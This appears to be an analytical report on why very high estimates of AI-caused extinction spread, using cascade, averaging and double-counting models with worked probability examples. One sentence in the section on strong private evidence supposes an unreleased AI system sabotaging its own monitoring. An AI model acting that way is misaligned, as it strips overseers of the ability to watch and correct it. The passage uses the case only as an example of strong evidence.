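# Belief cascades and the spread of very high estimates of catastrophic AI risk

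## The estimates to be explained and the cascade explanation

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term began as shorthand in online discussions among people worried about AI and reached the general press in 2023. Some researchers put the chance at 50% or more, which is what "a very high estimate" means in this report. The philosopher David Thorstad, pressed for a number in 2021, gave 0.00002%, or one in five million, for the period up to 2070. There is no record of past AI-caused extinctions to check either estimate against.

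One proposed explanation of the high estimates is that people adopt, repeat or amplify one another's numbers instead of weighing the evidence themselves. If this is right, a hundred people who say 50% may provide little more evidence than the first of them did, but if it is wrong, their agreement deserves some weight.

### What a p(doom) figure refers to

"Doom" has no fixed meaning. Some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society, as Scribner explains in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The choice of definition can greatly change the estimate. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance that most humans die within ten years of the building of powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity has "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" in the same period at 46%. Both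 figures appear in If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page from the companion site to a book on the danger of superintelligence. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That description could include outcomes in which most people survive.

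Time limits cause as much trouble. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as their developers intend, wrote in September 2026 that the odds of human extinction within the next decade were over 10%. If the yearly risk stayed constant, 10% over ten years would become about 65% over a hundred, so a person who shared that view of the next decade could report a very high estimate by looking further ahead. Many people give no time limit, which is the main difficulty with collections such as PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, as PauseAI points out. Time limits also change when people repeat estimates. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger's post correctly but a few lines later described it as a greater than 10% chance of destruction "by 2030", shortening ten years to about four.

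Some estimates also depend on whether anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is near the top of the range. In Digital Disruption's *Roman Yampolskiy*, a podcast interview of August 2025, he accepted a figure of 99.99% for extinction through AI within a hundred years, leaving room for a tiny chance that humanity would choose not to build superintelligence. In September 2026 he told another podcast, The Great Simplification (2026), that the number "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence", which is a claim about what happens if someone builds it. A listener who accepts that claim in full, but sees only an even chance that anyone builds superintelligence this century, should report a p(doom) of about 50%.

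Scribner reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, gave CNN an estimate of 10 to 20% in August 2026 and described such estimates as wild guesses in the same interview. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, gives no number but says doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Converting that to a probability would require an estimate of the chance of nuclear war. Of these recent public estimates, only Yampolskiy's is clearly very high.

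A single percentage also hides how much the speaker knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence for a star covers one side in six, the evidence against covers two, and ignorance covers the other three. Going by the sides you have seen, you might reasonably put the probability of a star at one in three. Similarly, a p(doom) of 25% could come from someone with solid evidence on both sides of the question, or from someone whose evidence for catastrophe amounts to 0.1%, whose evidence against it amounts to 0.3%, and who is ignorant about the other 99.6%. The second person has very little evidence to weigh against someone else's confident estimate, and so seems much more likely to copy it.

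### Odds and log-odds

Percentages are a poor way to compare figures this far apart. Going from 0.1% to 5% takes more evidence than going from 5% to 50%, even though it is a much smaller change in percentage points. The reason is clearer in odds, which compare the chance that the event happens with the chance that it does not. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The table below uses log-odds, which are the base-ten logarithm of the odds.

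| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1 to 999,999 | −6.0 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −3.0 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −2.0 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −1.3 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | −0.6 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | +2.0 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 to 1 | +4.0 |

Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. Suppose you learn something that is ten times as likely if doom is coming as if it is not. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, you multiply your odds by ten, which adds 1 to the log-odds. Someone who starts at 1% moves to about 9%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength takes that person to just over 50%. But if the second piece is just the first one repeated by a different friend, the estimate should stay at about 9%.

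The same arithmetic applies to Yampolskiy's nines. In the 2025 interview he said he kept meeting people who expected doom for reasons independent of his own, and that logically each such meeting added another nine. Going from 99.99% to 99.999% multiplies the odds by ten. The rule works if the reasons are independent and each is strong enough to multiply the odds by ten, but if the people he meets have all read the same books, it counts those books repeatedly. The remark may have been half a joke, and a year later he denied that the individual nines measured anything, but it explicitly describes a way to turn other people's opinions into a higher estimate.

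### One's own view and everyone else's

Private evidence is what a person knows about the question apart from other people's opinions, such as the results of their own experiments or behaviour they have seen in an AI system. An independent impression is the estimate a person would give from private evidence and arguments alone. An all-things-considered estimate is the one they give after also taking account of what others think.

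Hinton has given both his own estimate and one that takes other people's opinions into account. At a question-and-answer session in 2024 he put the risk at more than 50%, the figure that *If Anyone Builds It* quotes. He added that he does not usually say so, because other people think the risk is lower, and that 10 to 20% seemed plausible once he allowed for the opinions of everybody he knew. This lower figure, which is better known, therefore partly reflects his colleagues' opinions. People who move their own estimates towards it because it is Hinton's are also indirectly deferring to those colleagues, and may already have counted some of their opinions.

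Few people can neatly separate their own conclusions from what they have absorbed from others. The mathematician Timothy Gowers resolved in 2026 to think harder about the danger. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he admits that it is hard to tell what he has read from what he has worked out, and supposes that even his own thoughts are probably standard ones. An interviewer who asks for an independent impression may get a sincere answer that still depends on other people's views.

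### How 5% becomes the moderate position

In what economists call an information cascade, people rationally act on what others did and ignore their own evidence. In a belief cascade, the beliefs people state likewise no longer depend on their own evidence. The plainest published cascade explanation for very high estimates of catastrophic AI risk is a 2026 account of groupthink by the blogger titotal.

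titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, imagines a prominent thinker who writes about a new danger, such as mirror bacteria (synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and throws out 5% as the probability of doom. A few other thinkers read the report. When someone later asks for their own estimates, they anchor on the 5% or defer to the person who said it, and they end up clustered around it. Everyone else in the community now sees that a number of smart people say about 5%, reflects that they are less expert themselves, and says the same. Soon 5% is the consensus, "moderate" position. Had the first thinker said 0.1%, that might have become the norm instead.

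This thought experiment is about bacteria, and it does not show that anything similar happened with AI. But it does illustrate a definite claim, that the group's final figure depends on an accident at the start. The two accidents titotal compares lead to figures whose odds differ by a factor of about fifty, which is more than the difference in odds between 5% and 50%.

The cascade explanation also relies on two mechanisms, anchoring and deference, which can operate separately. Anchoring means starting from a number one has just seen and adjusting too little from it, even if its source has no credibility. In an experiment titotal cites, people who had just seen a high number come up on a roulette wheel gave higher guesses for how many African countries belong to the United Nations. Deference requires respect for the source, so hiding a famous forecaster's name would weaken deference but not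 anchoring.

What counts as a moderate estimate varies between groups. Gowers mentions that a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme position "in some circles". A belief cascade would produce such circles, but so would several other causes.

### Other routes to agreement

If most members of an organisation put p(doom) at 50% or more, perhaps they copied one another, as in titotal's story, and would have given different estimates if the first influential member had.

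Perhaps the people who now give very high estimates instead held these views all along and kept quiet, for fear of looking foolish or damaging their careers, until a few colleagues spoke up and made it safe. This is called a preference cascade. Nobody's private estimate changes, but from outside it looks as if people are changing their minds, because one public statement follows another.

Selection can make the average estimate inside an organisation working on AI risk very high even if its members have no influence on one another's views. People who think AI will probably kill everyone have a strong reason to take a job there, and people who think the danger is negligible have little reason to apply or stay.

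The remaining possibility is that the members all looked at the same experiments and arguments and independently arrived at high figures. They might be right, or they might equally have all made the same mistake. titotal gives the example of an imaginary man called Ed, who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and has to estimate the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within fifty years. Ed feels that it would be arrogant to be 99% sure it won't happen, so he says 5%, while the best scientific estimate is about 0.007%. A thousand people who reasoned like Ed would give the same answer even if they had never met. The form of a question can also shift many people's answers in the same direction. In one survey experiment, the public's median estimate of the chance of extinction through AI was 2% when people answered in percentages and one in 30 million when they filled in a "1-in-X" chance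 after seeing examples of rare events.

Real cases mix these processes. Someone who joins a safety organisation because of a high estimate may then defer to colleagues whose estimates are even higher. The line between copying and shared evidence is also blurred. A fellow mathematician handed Gowers a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a conference dinner, and Gowers finished it within a day. This was social influence, but it gave him arguments he could test rather than just a number to accept on someone's authority.

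A change in someone's stated estimate also doesn't show what caused it. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, reported a p(doom) above 80% in 2023, up from about 20% two years before, which is at least a sixteenfold rise in odds. New research, faster progress in AI or the opinions of colleagues could each have produced the same two figures.

### Why common, and why so high

Copying easily explains why an estimate is common in a group, but it does much less to explain why the estimate is so high. If people only copy or average the numbers they hear, nobody ends up above the highest starting number. titotal's example of a cascade ends at 5%. For a cascade to end at 50%, someone must have reached 50% or more for other reasons, or people must add to the numbers they hear, as in Yampolskiy's rule about the nines.

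A cascade can also hold estimates down. If the first respected voice says 0.1%, people whose private evidence points to 20% may shade their answers towards it or say nothing. Deference had this effect on Hinton's figure, and Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, works through a similar case with all the numbers showing. In 2025 the blogger Liam Robins multiplied out his probabilities for the steps of the argument for doom and got 37.5%. He found that far too high and discounted it to 3.38%. A year later the same exercise gave 42.22%. This time he put 60% of the weight on superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, whose median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%, and 40% on his own result:

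0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

Robins concedes that the weight is largely arbitrary, and so is the choice to average percentages. Averaging log-odds with the same weights would have given about 5%.

His published figure rose fivefold in a year of growing public alarm about AI, mostly because he deferred less to other people, though from outside the rise would look like a belief cascade. If he had kept the previous year's discount, the new evidence would have raised his estimate only to about 4%. Most of the increase came from dropping or reducing his three reasons for caution, two of which were deference to superforecasters and deference to AI developers and government officials who had seemed unworried. Other people's opinions did play some part in the rise, since he also noted that the developers had begun to sound the alarm themselves.

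## Theory: rational people who learn from what others do

Robins moved his estimate towards the superforecasters' because they might know something he did not, which most people would consider sensible. In 1992, economists working independently of one another showed that when everyone in a group reasons this way, the group can end up ignoring nearly everything its members know.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of two neighbouring restaurants. A hundred people know that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being better. Each has also had a private tip, and the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person can work out what the first person's tip was. It cancels out her own, so she falls back on the 51% and goes to A as well. She would have gone there whatever her tip,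 so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same problem she did. All hundred eat at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, named the phenomenon an informational cascade. They proved that under mild conditions a cascade is almost bound to start eventually, and they showed that it will often be a mistaken one. In their simplest version, two options are equally likely to be right at the outset, and each person's information is right with probability p. The chance that the group settles on the right option is then

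p(p + 1) ÷ [2(1 − p + p²)]

If each person's information is right 70% of the time, this comes to 75%, only slightly better than the 70% a person would achieve alone. If people could see one another's information, a large group would almost never be wrong.

### What the models assume

In both papers people decide one at a time, in an order they cannot choose, and each person sees all the earlier decisions but none of the evidence behind them. In the restaurant example, and throughout the paper by Bikhchandani and his co-authors, people have only two options, such as adopt or reject. Everyone knows how reliable other people's evidence is and that the others are reasoning correctly. Without that knowledge, the second diner could not have worked out the first diner's tip. The economists also treat each person's evidence as independent of everyone else's and leave out any reward for agreeing or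 penalty for dissent.

Opinion about AI risk only partly fits this model. People do speak up one after another, and some of their actions are coarse, such as signing an open letter or resigning from a company. But many of them publish their reasons, much of the evidence is public, and nobody knows how reliable anyone's judgement is. Bikhchandani and colleagues did think that scientific theories could spread by cascade. They point out that even most physicists can't examine the evidence for every major theory, so they accept the verdict of others. A theory's success should then depend on the reputation of its early supporters.

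### A worked example

Suppose everyone starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century. Each person in turn looks into the question privately and finds either alarming or reassuring evidence. The evidence points the right way 70% of the time, whether or not the danger is real. People speak out if their estimate reaches 10% and otherwise stay quiet. Everyone can see who spoke and who stayed quiet on their turn.

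A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Alarming evidence is 70/30, or 7/3, times as likely if the danger is real, so it multiplies the odds by 7/3. Reassuring evidence multiplies them by 3/7. For a first person with alarming evidence,

1/19 × 7/3 = 7/57

and odds of 7 to 57 are a probability of 7/64, or 10.9%. This person speaks out. With reassuring evidence the first person would drop to 2.2% and stay quiet. The table continues the calculation. "Public belief" means the probability that an onlooker with no evidence of their own would reach by watching everyone's behaviour.

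| What has happened so far | Public belief | Next person, if alarmed | Next person, if reassured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 10.9%, speaks | 2.2%, stays quiet |
| One person spoke | 10.9% | 22.3%, speaks | 5%, stays quiet |
| Two people in a row spoke | 22.3% | 40.1%, speaks | 10.9%, speaks |
| The first person stayed quiet | 2.2% | 5%, stays quiet | 1.0%, stays quiet |

Once two people in a row have voiced alarm, the third does too, whatever their own evidence. Onlookers therefore learn nothing from the third person or anyone after them, and the public belief stays at 22.3%. Each of these later people privately puts the risk at 10.9% if their own evidence is reassuring, or 40.1% if it is alarming. Onlookers see unanimous alarm, even though the people with reassuring evidence are only just above the threshold for speaking out.

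If the first person stays quiet, everyone stays quiet, because even alarming evidence only brings the second person's estimate back to 5%. This is a downward cascade. It differs from the self-censorship that comes before a preference cascade because quiet people with alarming evidence actually believe the 5% estimate and are not hiding a different view. If the danger is real, about 70% of the quiet people have evidence that would have made them speak if they had gone first.

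The remaining possibility is that the first person speaks and the second does not. Their evidence cancels out, the public belief returns to 5%, and the third person is in the position of the first. So the chance that the group ends up speaking out, call it S, depends only on a, the chance that any one person's evidence is alarming. The first person must be alarmed, and then either the second is alarmed too or the group starts again:

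S = a × [a + (1 − a) × S], which gives S = a² ÷ (1 − a + a²)

If there is no danger, a is 0.3 and S is 0.09/0.79, so the group raises a false alarm 11% of the time. If the danger is real, a is 0.7 and S is 0.49/0.79, or 62%, so the group misses it 38% of the time. Cascades also start quickly. The chance that none has started after ten people have had their turn is about 0.04%.

These rates depend heavily on the estimate at which people speak out. If they speak out at 4% instead of 10%, one alarmed person is enough to start a cascade of alarm, and it takes two quiet people in a row to start a cascade of silence. False alarms rise to 38% and missed alarms fall to 11%, but the public belief during a cascade of alarm is only 10.9%. If the threshold is 12%, a lone alarmed person never reaches it, so nobody ever speaks and the public belief stays at 5%.

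Cascades also depend on who speaks first. In the 1992 paper, everyone follows a first mover who has even slightly better information than the rest. Bikhchandani and colleagues call such people fashion leaders. In the example here, the first speaker needs a larger advantage because the public belief starts lower. If everyone knows that the first speaker's evidence is right 84% of the time, that speaker's statement alone raises the public belief to 21.6% and the cascade starts at once. According to the Talmud, the judges of the ancient Hebrew high court voted from least to most senior, which would have limited this kind of influence.

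### How high a rational cascade can go

The public belief stopped at 22% because the group stopped accumulating evidence soon after that belief passed the bar for speaking. A similar limit applies in general. Until a cascade starts, a reassured person would still stay quiet, so the public odds must be less than 7/3 times the odds at the bar. The last informative statement can multiply them by another 7/3. With a bar of 10%, the public belief therefore can't rise above about 38%, unless people began so worried that they would all have spoken anyway. An alarmed member of the cascade could reach 58% at most.

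Now suppose the statement that spreads is itself a very high estimate, so people make it only if they put the risk at 50% or more. Starting again from 5%, the first alarmed person reaches 10.9% and says nothing, so the group never moves. For the first speaker to reach 50% alone, the evidence would have to multiply the odds by 19, which means being right 95% of the time. A cascade could then start, and it would freeze at an estimate of 95%. But somebody with evidence that good has an excellent reason for a very high estimate without copying anyone.

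A broader limit applies with or without bars or cascades. People who update correctly cannot expect their beliefs to drift in a particular direction, so the public belief, averaged over all possible outcomes, stays where it started. In the worked example, the group ends at 22.3% about 14% of the time and at 2.2% about 86% of the time, which averages to 5%. A group starting at 5% therefore has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching 50%, because a higher chance would push the average above 5%. A community at 50% could be that one in ten, but if its starting point was sound, half of the communities that reached 50% would be right.

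So a rational cascade can explain why many people make the same alarmed statement on thin evidence, but it doesn't explain Yampolskiy's 99.99% estimate well.

### Why a cascade breaks easily

Bikhchandani and colleagues were at least as interested in how suddenly such agreement collapses. A cascade doesn't get stronger as more people join, because the later members add no information, whereas agreement does get stronger with numbers when people conform to avoid punishment or because they like to fit in. They show that a public signal weaker than one person's private information can be enough to break a cascade, even after millions have joined.

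In the worked example, even weak public evidence can end the cascade of alarm. People in it whose own evidence is reassuring still put the risk at 10.9%, just above the 10% bar for speaking up. If a reassuring finding is published, of a kind that is right just 53% of the time, the next such person falls below the bar and stays quiet. From then on, people's behaviour depends on their own evidence again. The cascade of silence is harder to break. People in it whose own evidence is alarming put the risk at only 5%, so it takes an alarming public finding of a kind that is right about 68% of the time. A single decent study could still end either cascade.

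The authors give a possible example of a downward cascade in farming. Iowa farmers who adopted hybrid corn between 1928 and 1941 had known about it for an average of nine years before adopting it, and the authors think further news of its effectiveness probably ended the cascade. But the farmers may simply have been cautious and waited for better evidence, which would produce the same figures.

Even the suspicion that things have changed can break a cascade. In another of their examples, there is a 10% chance that the truth is redrawn at random after the hundredth decision, so the right choice changes 5% of the time. If private information is right 90% of the time, the crowd reverses its choice more than 9% of the time. AI systems change every few months, and each new generation gives people reason to wonder whether the old conclusions still hold. If public opinion about the danger were a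 cascade, it would therefore change more often than the danger did.

If a rational cascade sustained the very high estimates, one credible piece of reassuring public evidence should bring many of them down quickly. People who keep the same very high figure for years, despite public evidence that they themselves accept as reassuring, must have some other reason for it.

### Exact probabilities and round figures

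The theory so far concerns people who either speak or keep quiet, whereas a p(doom) is a number. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of thirty years of research, defines a belief cascade as a situation in which a person who has received other people's reported beliefs makes a report that does not depend on their own private signal. This cannot happen if everyone truthfully reports an exact probability. In the worked example, suppose the first person says "2.2%" instead of keeping quiet. The second person then says "5%" if their evidence is alarming or "1%" if it is reassuring, so the third person can tell which kind of evidence they had. No information is lost, and the group's estimates converge on the truth.

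Banerjee had already noticed that herding depends on choices that hide information. His formal model allows a continuous range of options and still produces herds, but only because being slightly wrong in the model is no better than being very wrong. With a probability estimate, a close answer is better than a distant one, so people have reason to adjust their answers to fit what they know.

Cascades return when people report their beliefs coarsely. In the review's example, a person says only which of two outcomes is more likely, as in "this candidate will win". If everyone hears all the earlier reports, this is mathematically the same as the original model, so wrong cascades can occur. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that people talk this way because time and attention are limited, but they say that whether belief cascades occur in practice is an empirical question.

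A round figure reveals more than a yes-or-no answer but less than an exact probability. The review includes a calculation in which people choose whichever of several evenly spaced figures between 0 and 100% is closest to their own estimate. If each person's evidence is right 70% of the time and the only choices are 0, 50% and 100%, the first person says 50% whatever the evidence, and so does everyone after. With five figures the group does much better. But when the evidence is right only 51% of the time, even 49 figures work no better than three, because one person's evidence is too weak to move anyone from 50% to the next figure.

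People who give a p(doom) tend to choose from a few round numbers, such as 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. Suppose again that a group starts at 5%. If private evidence is right 70% of the time, rounding does little harm, since an alarmed first person (10.9%) says 10% and a reassured one (2.2%) says 1%. If it is right only 55% of the time, which may be more realistic for a question this uncertain, the alarmed person gets to 6.0% and the reassured one to 4.1%. Both say 5%, so everyone after them learns nothing from their answers and says 5% too. The pooled evidence of a hundred such people would typically justify about 28% if the danger were real and about 0.7% if it were not.

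This is close to titotal's account of how 5% becomes the moderate position, except that titotal's first thinker gives the number offhand. Rational listeners who knew that would give it no weight. The same rounding could keep a group at 50%. If the figures in use are 10%, 50% and 90%, then evidence that is right 69% of the time leaves everyone who starts at 50% still saying 50%. But rounding cannot move a group from 5% to 50%. It preserves the group's starting figure and doesn't explain where that figure came from.

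Odd figures like Robins' 17.42%, then, are more useful to other people than they look, provided that listeners know what went into them.

### Sharing reasons

If people share all their evidence along with their conclusions, no cascade forms and the ceiling disappears. If the danger were real, ten people in the worked example would typically have seven alarming pieces of evidence and three reassuring ones. Pooling these would raise the group's estimate from 5% to 61%, and twenty people with evidence in the same proportions would reach 98%. A community that shares its evidence could therefore reach a very high estimate honestly, if it had enough independent evidence.

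People seldom pass on everything, though. The 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues includes a version of the model in which each person learns the private information of the person immediately before, and wrong cascades still form and can last forever. If asking the previous person to explain their whole view takes even a little effort, at some point what you can already see is good enough that you copy instead of asking. In the simplest model, if getting private information takes any effort at all, nobody after the first person bothers to get it. Checking the case for AI doom takes weeks of reading, so it seems natural to members of the public, and perhaps to many researchers, to copy others instead.

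### Missing silence and very strong evidence

In the worked example, everyone could see who had stayed quiet. In real life, people see who signed an open letter but not who declined. The review describes a model by Guarino, Harmgart and Huck (2011) in which people see only how many others have acted, not how many had the chance to. A cascade of inaction cannot start, because nobody can see inaction. In a large population, a cascade of action is then certain, whether or not action is right. For public alarm about AI, this would be a serious bias towards speaking out. The bias weakens when people have some idea of their place in the order, since someone who comes late and sees few speakers can infer that many kept quiet. Researchers who have worked on AI for years probably have such an idea.

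People also choose when to speak, which the 1992 models do not allow. One objection to models of investor herds is that the herds vanish once investors can vary how much they invest, much as belief cascades vanish when people state exact probabilities. Chari and Kehoe (2002) argue in *On the Robustness of Herds* that herds can still form when investors also choose when to invest. Exact p(doom) figures may therefore offer less protection against cascades than the simple model implies.

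The other large qualification is that the outcome depends on how strong private evidence can get. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, studied people who learn from one another's coarse choices when evidence varies in strength. If there is a limit to how far any one person's evidence can move the log-odds, private evidence stops affecting choices once the public belief is further than that from the bar, and the group can stay wrong. If there is no limit, someone eventually has evidence strong enough to defy the crowd. Everyone else infers how strong it must have been, and the group ends up at the truth. An engineer who has watched an unreleased AI system sabotage its own monitoring might be such a person, if others could tell that the engineer's alarm rested on exceptional evidence. Reaching the truth may take a very long time, however, and no data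 could distinguish a world where such evidence is extremely rare from one where it does not exist.

Smith and Sørensen also let people differ in what they want. The group may then never agree. Beliefs can settle at a point where the record of past choices doesn't decide the question for anyone, and people of each type keep splitting between the two options. Differences in how much risk people will tolerate before they speak could permanently stall a debate about AI in this way, even if everyone is rational.

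In these models, a group that stays wrong forever also stays unsure, and a group that approaches certainty is almost always moving towards the truth. For a whole community to become both very confident and wrong, people must misjudge how much of what they hear is new.

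## Theory: averaging, double counting and the exchange of arguments

A rational listener has to work out what evidence another person's estimate is based on. Averaging that estimate with one's own is much easier, and in 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a group whose members revise their estimates only by averaging.

### Averaging

In DeGroot's model, each person gives a weight to every member of the group, including themselves, and each person's weights add up to one. In every round, people replace their estimates with a weighted average of everyone's estimates from the round before:

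new pᵢ = wᵢ₁p₁ + wᵢ₂p₂ + … + wᵢₙpₙ

Here pⱼ is person j's current estimate and wᵢⱼ is the weight person i gives it. Bikhchandani and colleagues call the assumptions of such models mechanistic, because the modelled people apply a fixed rule to opinions instead of drawing inferences from them.

An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so nobody's new estimate can exceed the highest one from the previous round. Since this is true of every round, nobody ever ends up above the highest starting estimate. If everyone listens to everyone else, at least indirectly, and keeps some weight on their own view, the group converges on a single figure, which is an average of the starting estimates weighted by each person's influence.

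Suppose one person starts at 95% and the rest of the group at 5%. In each round she gives 14% of her weight to the others and keeps 86% on her own estimate, while each of the others gives 6% to hers. Her influence works out at 6 ÷ (6 + 14), or 30%, so the group settles at

0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 5% = 32%

After one round she is at 82% and the others are at 10%. After ten rounds she is at 39% and they are at 29%. If they averaged log-odds instead of percentages, they would settle at about 24%.

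If she gives the others only 2% of her weight, her influence rises to 75% and the group settles at 72.5%. If she ignores them, everyone eventually reaches 95%, as long as they give her any weight. To pull the group above 50%, she must give the others combined less weight than each of them gives her. A very high estimate therefore remains after averaging only if the person who supplied it hardly changes it.

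The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen later built stubbornness into the rule itself. In their version people never entirely let go of the estimate they started with:

new pᵢ = sᵢ × (weighted average of current estimates) + (1 − sᵢ) × (person i's starting estimate)

The number sᵢ, between 0 and 1, is person i's openness to influence. Suppose the person at 95% has an openness of 0, the others have an openness of 0.5, and her estimate gets 30% of the weight in their averages. She stays at 95% and they settle at about 26%. The starting estimate is much like an independent impression, and the final one is like an all-things-considered estimate. This group never agrees, which is closer to the real debate about AI, but here too nobody's estimate can rise above the highest starting estimate.

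Early averaging models had trouble explaining lasting disagreement. In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get a community that splits into two camps, as real ones did. *Differentiation without Distancing* (Mäs and Flache, 2013) reviews the answers that later researchers tried. One answer is that people ignore anyone whose opinion is too far from their own. In a simulation where people listen only to those whose opinions differ from theirs by at most 20% of the scale, several camps form, but all lie inside the original range of opinions. If people have even a 1% chance of listening to someone further away, the camps eventually merge.

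Another answer is that people move away from the opinions of those they dislike. This can push a group's opinions beyond their original extremes, so it could in principle produce very high estimates among people who dislike the optimists. But Mäs and Flache found the experimental evidence inconclusive. Many experiments showed no such effect, and in some of those that did, people may have been moving towards one group rather than away from another.

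### Double counting

Averaging keeps your estimate between the lowest and highest estimates being averaged, because any weight you give one person has to come from somebody else or from yourself. If you instead treat every opinion you hear as new evidence, you add the opinions up, and your estimate can go outside that range.

*Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) models people who fail to allow for repetition in what they hear. A person's influence on the group then depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate they are. In *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010), people speak one after another and make a closely related mistake. They understand that earlier speakers had evidence of their own, but forget that those speakers had also listened to those before them.

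Suppose everyone starts at 1%, which is odds of 1 to 99. The first person has evidence that doubles the odds, and says 2%. Nobody else has any evidence of their own. Each listener assumes that the difference between a speaker's report and the shared starting point reflects that speaker's private evidence, and multiplies the odds by the factor each report implies. The second person hears one report, doubles the odds, and also says 2%. The third hears two reports of 2%, treats them as separate evidence, and multiplies the odds by four.

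| Person | Evidence as this person counts it | Odds multiplied by | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | own evidence | 2 | 2% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 2 × 2 | 4 | 3.9% |
| 4 | 2 × 2 × 4 | 16 | 13.9% |
| 5 | 2 × 2 × 4 × 16 | 256 | 72% |
| 6 | 2 × 2 × 4 × 16 × 256 | 65,536 | 99.85% |

From the third person on, everyone hears all that the previous speaker heard, plus that speaker's own report, which repeats the same evidence. Each person therefore counts the original evidence twice as many times as the person before. Person t counts it 2^(t−2) times, so the sixth person counts it sixteen times. The correct estimate for all six is 2%.

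Evidence that doubles the odds can be quite weak. It might point the right way only two times in three, in which case a group facing no danger at all would set off on this path one time in three. Eyster and Rabin give a general bound on how often rational people can go this wrong. If someone starts with a probability π that a claim is true, and the claim is false, the chance that they will hold a probability of q or more at any given point is at most

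[π ÷ (1 − π)] × [(1 − q) ÷ q]

For someone who starts at 1%, the chance of wrongly being at 99.85% is at most 1 in 65,536.

The same arithmetic works downwards. If the first person's evidence halves the odds instead of doubling them, the sixth person puts the risk at about one in 6.5 million. That is close to Thorstad's estimate of one in five million, although nothing suggests that he reached it by double counting. If double counting is offered as an explanation for the very high estimates, it could also explain some of the very low ones.

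Early evidence also counts for far more than later evidence. Suppose the second person finds reassuring evidence that exactly cancels the first person's alarming evidence. The estimates then run 2%, 1%, 2%, 3.9%, 13.9%, 72%. The reassuring evidence delays the climb by only one person, even though it should have stopped it.

Eyster and Rabin simulated groups that start at even odds, in which everyone gets some private evidence and reports an exact probability. The tenth person gave the true answer a probability of 5% or less in 11% of cases when the group double counted, against 0.2% when it was rational. The tenth person's estimate fell between 5% and 95% in only 0.3% of cases in double-counting groups, against 6% in rational ones. The public debate about AI doesn't look much like this, since Hinton gave 10 to 20% in 2024 and again in 2026, so full double counting could describe at most part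 of it.

Oddly, if a long sequence of double counters all report more than 90% but none reaches 99%, the claim is more likely false than true. Each heard enough agreement to push their estimate past 99%, so only contrary evidence of their own can have kept it lower.

### What the doubling depends on

In Eyster and Rabin's model, people double count only private evidence. If the first person's 2% came from a published paper and everyone knows that everyone has read it, listeners don't count it again, because they understand that the others were reacting to the same paper. This seriously limits the explanation, because much of the case for AI doom is in books and papers that the whole field has read. Eyster and Rabin suspect that repetition alone also persuades people, which their model leaves out. If so, public evidence could be double counted too, but by a different mechanism from the one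 in the table.

Listeners also have to take extreme reports at face value. The fifth person in the table treats the fourth's 13.9% as a sign of private evidence worth a factor of 16. A more careful listener might think nobody's evidence could be worth more than a factor of two. Eyster and Rabin suggest that such a listener would credit the speaker with the strongest evidence the listener thinks possible, and the odds would then double with each new person from the third onward. The estimates would run 2%, 2%, 3.9%, 7.5%, 13.9%, 24%, and pass 50% at the eighth person. This is Yampolskiy's rule about the nines with a factor of two, instead of ten, for each like-minded person.

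Most people also discount what others tell them to some extent. Suppose everyone gives each earlier report a weight w between 0 and 1, so that a report which should move the log-odds by one unit moves them by w. The first person's evidence then moves person t's log-odds by

w × (1 + w)^(t−2)

times as much as it moved the first person's. With full weight this is the doubling in the table. With half weight, the sixth person says 5.5% and the ninth says 79%. With a weight of a tenth, the sixth person says 1.1%, and the estimate doesn't pass 50% until the 47th person.

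People who discount one another by 90% can still talk themselves into near certainty because they hear so many people. A person's pass-through is how far their log-odds move when the log-odds they see from others all move by one unit. In this example it is the weight on each report multiplied by the number of reports. The twelfth person hears eleven reports at a tenth of their value, so the pass-through is 1.1. Runaway growth requires a pass-through above one, because otherwise nobody without new evidence can end up further from the starting point than the furthest person they have heard.

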